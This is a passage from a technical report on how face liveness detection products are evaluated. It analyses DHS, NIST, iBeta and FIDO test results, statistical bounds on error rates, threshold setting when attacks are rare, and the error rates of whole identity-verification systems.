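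The active product that met both thresholds was Idemia's, which wrongly flagged 4.8% of genuine users (BPCER) and missed 3.3% of attacks (APCER). Identy.io's active product stopped every attack but flagged 6% of genuine users, narrowly missing the BPCER threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

Aware was the only company known at the time to have entered both groups, and its results show that the order of the classes does not predict what a detector will miss. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the company's active product stopped all attacks in classes A and B, and its passive product stopped all those in class C. The passive product still failed the APCER threshold, so it must have missed too many of the simpler attacks. A detector's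 errors depend on how similar an attack looks to a genuine face, which the classes do not measure because they describe how much effort an attack takes.

The Maryland Test Facility, which ran the rally for DHS, publishes each product's error rates under an alias. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains that vendors can choose whether to reveal their alias. Companies with good results have more reason to reveal it, so the identified vendors are not a typical sample of the market.

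### How DHS reports the worst case

The rally's published APCER is the product's error rate on the attack subtype it handled worst within its worst class. Incode gives an example in which a product misses none of the attacks in three subtypes and 13% in a fourth. The published figure would be 13%, while the average would be 3.25% if all four subtypes had the same number of attacks.

Incode argues that buyers should look at the results for every subtype, not only the published figure. A bank could then see whether a product is weak against printouts, which anyone can make, or against attacks that require expensive equipment.

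A worst-case figure also tends to exaggerate the true rate when each subtype contains few attacks. Suppose a product misses 2% of attacks in each of 12 subtypes, and the tester presents 50 attacks of each. For any one subtype, the chance that the product misses three or more is about 7.8%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 12 is

1 − (1 − 0.078)¹² ≈ 62%

The published APCER would be at least 6%, three times the true rate, more than half the time. A product tested on more subtypes would look worse on average than an equally good product tested on fewer.

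Small samples also make the rankings less reliable. The APCERs of 1.7% for Paravision and 3.3% for Idemia match one and two missed attacks out of 60. If the worst subtypes did contain 60 attacks each, one more miss would have given Paravision's product the same APCER as Idemia's, and the 95% confidence interval for the Paravision product's error rate on that subtype would run from nearly zero to about 9%.

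### Passive and active products compared

In both DHS evaluations, passive products tended to flag fewer genuine users than active ones. But in the rally, active products were more likely to meet the threshold for stopping attacks, possibly because a prompted movement or a series of frames gives the detector evidence that one selfie lacks.

The sample is too small to show whether active products detect attacks better than passive ones. Four of the 18 products in the rally met the APCER threshold, and three of those four were active. Four products picked at random from the 18 would include at least three active ones about 8% of the time. Vendors also choose their own detection thresholds, so some of the difference may come from vendors of active products accepting more false alarms to catch more attacks.

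As in 2024, DHS ran the passive products on stored samples and the active ones on live users, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a company announcement. An active product's BPCER therefore includes people who misunderstood a prompt or held the phone badly. Passive products would face some of these problems in a real app, but the problems were less likely to affect pictures the testers had already collected.

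Timings are also hard to compare. Paravision describes its product as about ten times faster than the best active one, Idemia's, because it took 2.3 seconds and Idemia's took 23. But the 2.3 seconds is the time the software needed to process a sample, while the 23 seconds covers the user's whole session. Taking a selfie also takes time, so the difference for users is probably smaller.

Paravision also says that its product beat the best active product on security and user experience. This is true of Idemia's product, the only active one that met every threshold. But Identy.io's product had a lower APCER, at 0%, and 96.3% of its users were satisfied. The rally did not measure satisfaction with passive products.

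These results show that a passive product can have both a low BPCER and a low APCER on good stored pictures. But only one of the 12 did, so a bank cannot expect the same from passive products in general. A fairer comparison would have the same volunteers use complete passive and active apps, with the same lighting, phones and number of attempts.

### Why the scores cannot be compared directly

A product's results can differ between evaluations even if the software stays the same. The table lists some of the main differences in evaluation design.

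| | NIST, 2023 | DHS demonstration, 2024 | DHS rally, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Fixed | Phones | Phones |
| Who set the threshold | NIST | Vendors | Vendors |
| BPCER requirement | Fixed at 1% for comparison | Below 3% | Below 5% |
| Main APCER figure | Separate for each attack type | Highest across phones and attack species | Worst subtype in the worst class |

The most important difference between the NIST and DHS tests is when the threshold was set. NIST adjusted each algorithm's threshold after seeing its scores on the test images, so the best-known figures all refer to a BPCER of 1%. Vendors in the DHS test had to set the threshold beforehand, so a product could separate genuine users from attacks well and still fail because scores on the test phones were higher or lower than the vendor had expected. DHS's method is closer to how a bank uses a product, while NIST's better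 isolates how well the algorithm separates the two groups.

The BPCER limit rose from 3% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, so the pass counts for those years do not show that products improved. Nine of 15 passive products met the limit in 2024 and eight of 12 in 2025. Idemia's active product met it in 2025 with a BPCER of 4.8%, which would have been too high in 2024.

The attacks also differed between tests. ID R&D's best NIST entry missed 42% of attacks of two undisclosed types in 2023, yet the company's product missed none in the 2024 DHS demonstration. The software may have improved, the DHS attacks may have been easier for it, or its threshold may have been stricter. The APCER of Idemia's active product rose from 0% in 2024 to 3.3% in 2025, which could equally be due to different attacks.

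Even matching the products is difficult, because DHS assigned new aliases for the rally:

| Alias | 2024 demonstration | 2025 rally |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Unnamed product that stopped every attack | Incode |
| P9 | ID R&D | Paravision |
| A1 | Idemia | Aware |

Paravision's product was P8 in the demonstration, according to Paravision (2025). The label "P9" refers to different products in the two sets of results, so comparing them by label would wrongly suggest that one product had gone from missing no attacks to missing 1.7% of the type it handled worst.

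A current product may also differ from the version DHS tested. Incode says it submitted a fixed configuration to the rally and has since changed its settings. A buyer using these results should ask the vendor which alias it had, which version and threshold DHS tested, and how that version did on each subtype of attack.

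## What laboratory certification establishes

Government evaluations test many products at once but happen only occasionally. A vendor that wants independent evidence between evaluations can hire a laboratory to test its product alone. Laboratories usually follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD). Vendors often present a good result as a certificate, although the standard sets no pass mark.

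### What the laboratory does

The laboratory first defines what it is testing, and ISO/IEC distinguishes three cases. A PAD subsystem test measures only whether the product recognises attacks. A data capture test covers products that combine PAD with image-quality checks, so the tester may not know which one stopped an attack. A full-system test adds the face matcher, and an attack succeeds only if it also matches the account holder.

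This choice affects the error rate. Suppose a detector misses 10% of prints, and the matcher accepts 60% of the prints that get through. The APCER is then 10%, but the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which a full-system test measures, is 6%.

The laboratory then chooses the attack instruments, presents each one a set number of times and reports the errors. Its report must describe the product's settings, the types of attack and how much the testers knew about the detector. The standard leaves the choice of attacks and the number of permitted misses to others. The Biometrics Security iTC, a technical group that commented on the 2017 edition, complained that the relevant clause mainly defined metrics and gave little information about how to test.

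No laboratory can test every possible attack. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) gives the example of fingerprint recognition, where existing materials alone could produce tens of thousands of species of attack instrument. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of presentations.

### iBeta's three levels

iBeta, a test laboratory accredited by a NIST programme, sorts attacks by the effort they require. The table shows the limits from iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*.

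| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per species | 8 hours | 2–4 days | 7 days |
| Tester's expertise | None | Moderate | Significant |
| Cost limit per artefact | $30 | $300 | Not stated |
| Attacks the product may accept | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Genuine users it may refuse | 15% | 15% | 10% |

The permitted miss rate rises with the level because the attacks become harder to detect. iBeta uses six species of attack. In a Level 1 test of PAD alone, it aims to present 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations, alternating, for each species, or about 900 attacks and 300 genuine presentations in total. Volunteers pose for the photos and videos that iBeta copies, which makes the copies better and the test harder.

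iBeta's table doesn't specify whether the miss limit applies to each species or to all attacks together. If a Level 2 test used 900 attacks, nine misses would be 1% of the total. But if all nine came from one species with 150 attacks, the product would have missed 6% of that species.

The limit on the share of genuine users a product may reject is lenient. iBeta originally had no limit, then set one at 20% and later lowered it to 15%, which is still three times the limit in the 2025 DHS rally. A vendor could pass with a strict threshold and then sell the product with a looser one. iBeta's public list of results gives the limit for each product, not the measured rejection rate, so a buyer needs the full report to see that rate.

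Three hundred genuine presentations are also too few to measure a low error rate precisely. ISO/IEC recommends enough presentations to satisfy the "Rule of 30", which requires at least 30 observed errors for an estimate within about 30% of the true rate. A product with a BPCER of 3% would produce about nine errors in 300 presentations.

iBeta calls a successful result "conformance" and says that it is not a certification of the product. It publishes letters only with the vendor's written consent, so the list does not show how many products failed. By mid-July 2026, the list included Level 3 letters for three companies: Incode, Shufti Pro and Yoti.

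### The FIDO Alliance's requirements

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its sign-in standards, issues certificates. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) describes a full-system test that accredited laboratories carry out for remote face verification.

The laboratory selects 14 species of attack. Six are from Level A, which includes printed photos and photos on a phone, and eight are from Level B, which includes paper masks and videos on a screen. It makes one instrument of each species for each of 15 volunteers and presents every instrument ten times:

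14 species × 15 volunteers × 10 attempts = 2,100 attempts

The product may accept at most 10 of the 150 attempts for any species (about 7%) and at most 84 of all 2,100 attempts (4%). Because of the overall limit, a product can reach the species limit on no more than eight of the 14 species.

FIDO's test does not include Level C attacks, such as silicone masks and 3D-printed faces, so a FIDO certificate is no evidence of resistance to them. iBeta's Level 2 includes some masks made of more specialised materials, so it is not equivalent to FIDO's Level B.

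The laboratory must check that each instrument imitates its volunteer well enough, for example by testing whether it passes a face matcher without PAD. It must also tell the vendor well in advance how it will make the instruments. Advance notice makes the FIDO test fairer and more consistent between laboratories, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence of how the product would handle an unexpected attack.

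FIDO applies its attack limits to the number of observed misses, with no margin for chance. If a product truly missed 10% of attacks of one species and the attempts were independent, it would still have about an 11% chance of meeting the limit for that species. FIDO does allow for chance when it tests how often the complete system refuses genuine users. It calculates an 80% confidence interval for that rate, and the top of the interval must be below 7%, or 5% for some certificates.

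### What NIST requires of remote checks

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4), applies to organisations that verify people's identities for US federal services. Providers that compare faces remotely must use presentation attack detection (PAD) with an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7%, and their PAD tests must conform to ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023. Meier's *FaceTec's Recommendations to SP 800-63A-4.2pd* criticised an earlier draft, noting that it allowed a rate of up to 15%.

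The provider must also have independent organisations test its attack detection periodically. It must assess its biometric technology under conditions similar to actual use, including on the devices it expects users to have, and publish at least a summary of the results. These duties matter because a laboratory may test in good light on only a few phones.

The guidelines don't specify which types of attack to test or how many attempts to make. A claim of an IAPAR below 7% could therefore rest on a test of simple prints or one of elaborate masks. NIST also allows the matcher to fail to recognise a genuine user at most 1 time in 100, but sets no separate limit on BPCER.

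### What a perfect score proves

A score of zero misses does not mean that the true miss rate is zero. Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of attacks of one species. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses none of n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 150 attempts, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198, or about 2%. A detector with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. A detector that misses 1% of attacks would get a perfect score about 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰), so a customer who sees only a perfect score can't distinguish it from a detector that misses none.

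More attempts lower the bound:

| Independent attempts without a miss | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

The 0.33% bound for 900 attempts applies to the average miss rate across iBeta's six species. A detector that missed 2% of attacks from one species and none from the other five would have that same average, so the 2% bound for each species is more relevant to security.

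The attempts may not be independent either. A FIDO test makes 150 attempts for each species, ten with each of 15 instruments, and each instrument is made from a different volunteer's face. If all ten attempts with an instrument gave the same result, the test would have only 15 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 18%. The right bound is probably between 2% and 18%, because the laboratory varies how it presents each instrument. FIDO accounts for this problem when it tests genuine users. If 25 people make ten attempts each and no errors occur, it calculates the bound from the 25 people, not the 250 attempts.

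Vendors do not always mention this uncertainty. Innovatrics' *Level 1 iBeta Presentation Attack Detection Conformance* reports that the company's product detected all 1,500 attacks and concludes that "it accepts 0% of presentation attacks". Even if all 1,500 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the acceptance rate would be 0.2%, and it would apply only to the mix of attacks iBeta used. In NIST's 2023 evaluation, one Innovatrics algorithm missed 35% of close-up prints and tablets. The software version and threshold may have differed, but the contrast shows that a perfect score in one test is a poor guide to results in another.

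### Attacks, phones and versions outside the test

The statistical bound applies only to the attacks, phones and software version tested. More attempts under the same conditions would lower the bound but not extend it to other attacks, phones or software versions.

iBeta's letters therefore name the software version and the capture device. Regula, for example, has letters for version 6.2 of its web service at Level 1 and version 6.4 at Level 2. When it released version 7.2, it had that version tested at both levels again. A customer who uses a later version has no direct test result for it, even if the product's name is the same.

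According to FIDO Alliance (2024), face verification certificates list the version and the test environment, and expire after three years. In a related programme for biometric components, some software updates need only a retest on data from the earlier test. Such a retest is quick and shows whether the update made performance on that data worse, but it can't show how the new version handles attacks that have appeared since the earlier test.

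FIDO laboratories vary the lighting, pose and expression of genuine users, but the requirements allow them to leave out environments that may increase false rejections. A certified product could therefore refuse many people in the dark, as some products did in Howard and colleagues' study.

### The case for and against certification

Even a small test can identify a very weak product. The product that missed 88% of printouts and screens in the 2024 DHS demonstration would almost certainly fail both iBeta's Level 1 and FIDO's test. A product that missed 10% of one species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of detecting all 150 independent attempts. Certification also lets a bank require the same minimum from every vendor without building its own laboratory.

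Andrew Bud, the chief executive of iProov, praised FIDO's programme in a FIDO Alliance announcement as a much-needed quality benchmark. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*, iProov was the first vendor to receive the certificate. One editor of the current requirements is also affiliated with the company. iProov's support is therefore not independent, though the argument for a common minimum does not depend on who makes it.

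Bringer (2024), in *Brief comments on 63B-4*, told NIST that existing tests cannot find the vulnerabilities of the best products. He recommended security evaluations under ISO/IEC 19792 or 19989, in which the evaluator looks for weaknesses instead of working through a fixed set of attacks. This is closer to what a determined attacker does, but the results depend more on the evaluator's skill, so products are harder to compare.

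A pass is also a poor way to rank products. Of two products with the same certificate, one may have missed no attacks and the other 84, and a vendor that has passed only Level 1 may not have tried Level 2. In another comment to NIST, the contractor Peraton warned that an iBeta level number may not be a fair indicator.

Passing a higher level of certification does not ensure that a vendor's products will pass other tests. Incode Omni passed iBeta's Level 2 in January 2023, but the passive product Incode entered in the 2025 DHS rally exceeded the limit for accepted attacks. The software, attacks and scoring may all have differed, so neither result disproves the other. A buyer can reasonably use certification to exclude products, but needs detailed error rates and a trial on its customers' phones to choose among the rest.

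### A separate specification for injection attacks

PAD certification does not cover injection attacks. FIDO requires vendors to document their protections against injection, but the laboratory checks only the documents. NIST requires providers to look for signs of virtual cameras and manipulated media but names no standard for testing these defences.

The European standards body CEN published a separate test specification, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It covers injection attacks and whether the system still accepts genuine users, but not presentation attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107 covers, according to the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026).

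CEN/TS 18099 is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full European standard. In July 2026, it was still the only formal specification in use for testing resistance to injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. iProov (2025) reports passing a test against the specification by the laboratory Ingenium in September 2025, and iBeta began offering such tests in June 2026.

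ISO and IEC are developing the European specification into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. They circulated a first working draft in April 2025 and plan to publish the standard in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

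## Setting the threshold when attacks are rare and misses go unnoticed

A test laboratory decides how many attacks to present. iBeta, for example, aims for about three attacks for every genuine presentation. At a bank, nearly everyone who sends a selfie is a genuine customer, so most alarms can be false even with an accurate detector. The rarity of attacks also makes the threshold hard to set well.

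### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank checks one million selfies, 1,000 of which are attacks, using a detector with an APCER of 2% and a BPCER of 1%.

| | Checks | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Attacks | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,970 | 989,030 |

If 1,000 of every million verification attempts are attacks, a detector that catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine attempts will raise 10,970 alarms. Only 980 of these, or about 9%, are real attacks. Genuine attempts outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces about ten times as many false alarms as real ones.

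If π is the share of checks that are attacks, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

π(1 − APCER) / [π(1 − APCER) + (1 − π) × BPCER]

The table applies this formula to other attack rates, keeping APCER at 2%. The last column uses a BPCER of 5.4%, which Howard and colleagues' model predicts for a typical product in low light.

| Attack rate | Real alarms, BPCER 1% | Real alarms, BPCER 5.4% |
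|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.6% | 66.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 94.8% |

The bottom row is close to the mix of attacks and genuine attempts in NIST's evaluation, where almost every alarm from such a detector would be real. At a bank, nine out of ten alarms from the same detector could be false.

The 5.4% column is an extreme case because it assumes every customer takes their selfie in the dark. If only a fifth of them did, the overall BPCER would be 1.9% and about 5% of alarms would be real attacks. Those customers would account for 57% of the false alarms.

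Real attack rates are uncertain and probably differ a lot between services. About 1 in 20 of the real sessions that Ramoly and colleagues examined was an attack, although those sessions may not represent the service's ordinary traffic. At that rate, about 84% of the alarms from a detector with a BPCER of 1% would be correct.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. With 1,000 attacks in a million checks and a BPCER of 1%, even a detector that missed no attacks would be right in only 9.1% of its alarms. Cutting BPCER to 0.1%, without catching any more attacks, would raise the share to nearly half.

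*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software flagged all 20, wrongly flagging just 1 in 100,000 harmless records would make a third of its alarms false. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such software can be.

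Axelsson also warned that staff learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. He cited studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. He knew of no such experiments on computer intrusions. His warning applies to face verification only where staff review the flagged selfies, and many apps just ask the user to try again.

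Reviewing every alarm also takes time. At two minutes each, the 10,970 alarms in the example would take 366 hours. A BPCER of 5.4% would produce 54,926 alarms and 1,831 hours of work, nearly all of it spent on genuine customers.

### Weighing a missed attack against a refused customer

In principle, a bank should choose the threshold T with the lowest expected cost. With A attacks and G genuine users, that cost is

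A × APCER(T) × (cost of a missed attack) + G × BPCER(T) × (cost of refusing a genuine user)

Suppose a looser threshold would raise APCER from 2% to 4% and lower BPCER from 1% to 0.5%. In the example with 1,000 attacks, the bank would miss 20 more attacks and refuse 4,995 fewer customers. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost less than about 250 times as much as a refusal. If 1 in 100 attempts were attacks, the bank would miss 200 more attacks and refuse 4,950 fewer customers, so the break-even ratio would fall to about 25.

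The best threshold therefore depends on the attack rate, which the bank does not know. The threshold can also affect that rate, because attackers are likely to return to a service that has accepted them.

The harm of refusing a genuine person is also easy to underestimate, because a refusal can itself create a security risk. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) draws on Reddit posts and interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people about identity checks for US government services. It describes how inaccessible checks push these users into less secure channels. The study is too small to show how often this happens.

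Letting people try again makes false alarms less harmful. A second attempt helps someone who moved during the first, but it helps less if the phone or the room caused the false alarm, since neither has changed. Retries also give attackers more chances. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made three attempts would have a 5.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

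### The pressure to loosen the threshold

Refused customers call the help desk or go elsewhere, and the bank notices both, but a missed attack usually goes unnoticed at the time. A bank that responds only to the problems it can see will therefore tend to loosen its threshold.

Howard and colleagues similarly argue that because most presentations in operation are genuine, system owners may feel pressure to reconfigure their systems to let more users through "at the expense of detecting presentation attacks". If a product is sensitive to capture conditions, keeping its BPCER low in bad conditions can also weaken its attack detection in good ones.

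Suppose, for example, that scores for genuine users and for attacks each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a higher score indicates a more likely attack. In good light, genuine users average 0 and attacks average 4.38. Low light raises the genuine average to 0.72. The bank first uses a threshold of 2.33, then raises it to 3.05 to reject fewer genuine customers in low light.

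| | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 3.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users flagged, low light | 5.4% | 1% |
| Genuine users flagged, good light | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks accepted, good light | 2% | 9% |

Complaints from customers who verify in the dark fall by four-fifths. But an attacker in good light is now more than four times as likely to succeed, and the bank sees no sign of this. Customers in good light gain little because few of them had a problem.

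Nobody appears to have measured this effect in practice. Howard and colleagues tested only genuine users and did not study how operators set their thresholds. Their results show a reason for such pressure, but not whether operators give in to it or how many attacks they miss as a result. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026), which examines how changes in image data affect the thresholds of face matchers, also describes this part of deployment as largely underexplored.

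There is some indirect evidence that complaints influence settings. In Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025), Arun Vemury, who directs the biometric technology centre at DHS, said that vendors looking for a balance often rely on their customers to report how much fraud gets through and how many real people the system blocks. If those customers hear about refusals sooner than about fraud, their reports will favour a looser threshold.

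A bank could loosen the threshold only for dark pictures, but an attacker could then turn off the lights to face the looser threshold. Asking the user to find better light avoids this problem because the threshold stays the same. Howard and colleagues instead recommend choosing a product that is already robust, such as the one in their study whose BPCER never exceeded 2%.

### Why an operator's own records do not reveal APCER

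An operator cannot calculate APCER from live traffic alone, because the attacks are unlabelled. It can count alarms, but many combinations of attack rate, APCER and BPCER produce the same count. Each row below gives 10,970 alarms in a million checks.

| Attacks | APCER | BPCER | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.097% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.000% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.098% | 1,000 |
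| 5,000 | 50% | 0.851% | 2,500 |

Reviewing all the alarms would distinguish some of these cases. Reviewers who made no mistakes would find 980 attacks among the alarms in the second row and 2,500 in the fourth. But 980 detected attacks could be 98% of 1,000 attacks or half of 1,960, so APCER would still be unknown. The review would give a good estimate of BPCER, because nearly all the accepted users are genuine.

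Vemury told Nextgov that when a system rejects a real person, it is easy to think it has caught a fraudster. He also said it was hard to tell failed attackers from people who had abandoned a check because it was too much trouble. An operator that counts every refusal as prevented fraud will therefore conclude that a detector with a high BPCER is working especially well.

Some missed attacks are discovered later, perhaps when a victim receives a bill for a loan. An error rate based only on these cases is too low. If the bank in the example learned of 5 of its 20 missed attacks, it would calculate an APCER of 5/985, or 0.5%, instead of 2%. A recent month will also look safer than an older one, because victims have had less time to notice.

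### Ways to monitor a live system

NIST's current identity guidelines recommend that organisations track measures including confirmed, suspected and user-reported fraud, the failure rate at each step, abandoned attempts, help-desk calls and requests for redress. Comparing these figures over time can show that something has changed. However, the fraud measures are shares of all transactions rather than of attacks, so they cannot be used to calculate APCER.

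NIST also recommends an "estimated adjusted fail rate", which corrects the number of failures for attempts that the organisation suspects were fraudulent. The correction is useful if the suspicion has a separate basis, such as a phone number that appears in many applications. If the organisation relies on the liveness alarm itself, the calculation is circular, because every false alarm counts as suspected fraud and disappears from the failure rate.

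Victims are one source of labels. NIST requires identity providers to notify people after a successful check, usually at a confirmed postal address or phone number, and to explain what to do if they did not take part. Providers must also offer a way to report suspected fraud. These reports can reveal impersonation of a real person, but not the use of an invented identity, which has no owner to complain. NIST also recommends that agencies and companies using a provider tell it what their fraud investigations found. It requires these agencies and companies to review the provider's fraud checks periodically and adjust thresholds.

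Manual review can also find missed attacks, but a random sample of accepted selfies contains very few. In the example, 20 of the 989,030 accepted checks are attacks, or about 1 in 49,000. A random sample of 10,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none, so finding none is weak evidence that the detector is working.

Reviewing the accepted pictures with the most suspicious scores is more efficient. If 15 of the 20 missed attacks were among the 10,000 accepted pictures closest to the threshold, reviewers could find up to 15 with the same work. They would still miss any attack that the detector scored as an ordinary face, so this sample cannot give an overall APCER either. Adding a smaller random sample of the other pictures gives some chance of finding such an attack.

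Human reviewers also make mistakes, as Sanders and Jenkins's volunteers did with realistic masks. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) covers a related task, in which people review pairs of faces that a matcher has wrongly accepted as the same person. The pairs came from four commercial matchers at four security settings, and reviewers' ability to spot the errors depended on both the matcher and its setting. Human review therefore works better with some products than with others.

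Planned attacks avoid the labelling problem because the operator knows which sessions are attacks. NIST recommends periodic independent tests of fraud defences, including red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. If testers made 300 independent attempts and the system accepted six, the estimated APCER would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Repeating the same attempts after a software update or threshold change would show whether detection had worsened. As with certification, the result applies only to the attacks the testers tried.

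*TS 119 461* (2025), a specification for identity-proofing services from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, similarly requires providers to state goals for both false acceptance and false rejection. Providers must regularly test their performance against these goals and keep up with new threats. An accredited laboratory must also test their detection of presentation and injection attacks every two years, starting before the end of 2026. ETSI does not prescribe how providers run their own tests, so two providers could meet the requirement with very different evidence.

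### How errors add up across a whole system

A genuine user has to pass the document check and the face match as well as the liveness check. If the errors are independent, the share of genuine users who get through is

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × (1 − e₃)

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the shares each step refuses. Three steps that each refuse 10% together accept 72.9%. If the same people fail at every step, perhaps because they have poor cameras, the system accepts up to 90%. If different people fail at each one, it accepts only 70%.

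NIST allows document checks to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and face matchers to reject up to 1% of genuine users. A system at both limits with a BPCER of 1% would accept 88.2% of genuine users (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99). With a BPCER of 5.4%, it would accept 84.3%.

DHS examined this problem in *A Quantitative Framework for Evaluating Remote Identity Validation Systems* (2025), using components from its earlier technology demonstration. The paper covered 3,024 combinations of document checks, face matchers and liveness checks. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC, a US government contractor, employs the DHS paper's lead authors and uses these figures to promote independent testing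 as a service. Vemury told Nextgov that 5% of the combinations let genuine users through at least 90% of the time.

Most of the refusals in a typical combination must have come from the document check, so the 46% figure does not mean that liveness checks refuse half of all users. Biometric Update reports that nine of the 16 matchers in the demonstration rejected fewer than 1% of genuine users. The median passive liveness product made no errors on genuine users, and the median active one accepted 85% of them. DHS has not published detailed results for the document check, and Vemury told Nextgov that its error rates were so large that releasing them could help criminals.

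Document checks were still weak in the 2025 DHS rally. One of the seven products met the security target and another met the ease-of-use target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

DHS tested the three kinds of component separately, with different groups of people and documents, so it presumably calculated the results for whole systems rather than measured them. Those results also include combinations that perhaps no vendor sells. A company that chooses components that work well together could do better than the median.

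These results also show why an operator should record failures at each step. A bank that knows only that half its customers fail verification might loosen the liveness threshold because that setting is easy to change. If the document check caused most of the failures, the bank would accept more attacks and still refuse most of the same customers.

### Five commercial systems in people's homes

In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) measured five complete systems instead of combining the results of separate tests. They worked with the General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that runs the government sign-in service Login.gov. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people photographed their identity documents and took selfies with their own phones, in their own surroundings. Each person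 used all five systems in random order and was not told whether they had passed.

The table gives each system's false negative rate, which is the share of genuine people with valid documents whom it refused for any reason. The vendors appear under aliases.

| System | Genuine users refused | Margin for group differences | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
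| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black or African American; darkest skin tones (both higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None reported |

Even the best system refused more than one genuine user in ten. If it received 1,000 attacks in a million checks and stopped every one, less than 1% of the checks it refused would be attacks.

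The margins account for the number of groups. Fatima and colleagues compared 13 groups by race or ethnicity, gender, age and skin tone. Testing each group separately at the usual 5% level would have given them a 49% chance of finding at least one difference where none existed, if the tests were independent. Instead, they drew 1,000 random samples of their participants, with replacement, and recalculated every group's error rate for each sample. They took the largest change in any group's rate in each sample as a measure of what chance alone could produce, and used these changes to set one margin for each system.

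A group whose error rate falls within the margin may still face a higher rate than average. Badger's average was 14.3%, but a group could have had a rate of 22% without counting as different. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 participants, which widened the margins. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all had error rates for this group close to the upper limit.

Dingo's error rate for Black participants was above 21.3%, at least a third higher than its average. NIST requires that face matching perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. That limit applies to matching, while Dingo's figure covers the whole process, but the comparison suggests the difference was serious. NIST also requires one fixed threshold for everyone, so a provider cannot correct a difference by giving each group its own threshold.

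The study may understate the error rates because it excludes people who gave up before trying all five systems. Fatima and colleagues included known fraudulent attempts at random so that a vendor could not do well by accepting everyone, but they did not report how many of these attempts succeeded. Without that figure, the study does not show how well the systems detect fraud, and the systems with the lowest refusal rates could have been the least secure.

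The published error rates also combine failures in taking the pictures, checking the document, matching the face and detecting attacks, so they do not show how many people the liveness checks refused. According to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, the agency planned to examine which step caused the most refusals and whether people with newer or more expensive phones were refused less often.

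## What a missed attack allows and which other controls limit it

When a liveness check misses an attack, the face matcher runs next and offers little protection against a good copy of the right person's face.

### Why a good copy also passes the matcher

In 2017, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel, in *Deeply Vulnerable*, tested five matchers on public datasets of attacks. Three were neural networks, one used an older statistical method, and one was a commercial product. Each network turns a face into a list of numbers called a template, which has between 128 and 4,096 entries depending on the network. The software then measures how closely the template of the new picture, A, points in the same direction as the template of the reference, B:

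similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The matcher accepts the person if the similarity is above a threshold. In an invented example with only two numbers per template, the reference is (3, 4). A genuine selfie gives (4, 3), a print of the same person gives (15, 8) and a stranger gives (1, 0). The similarities are 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60, so a threshold of 0.85 stops the stranger but not the print. A threshold of 0.93 would stop the print too, but it would also refuse the account holder whenever poor light reduced their similarity to 0.92.

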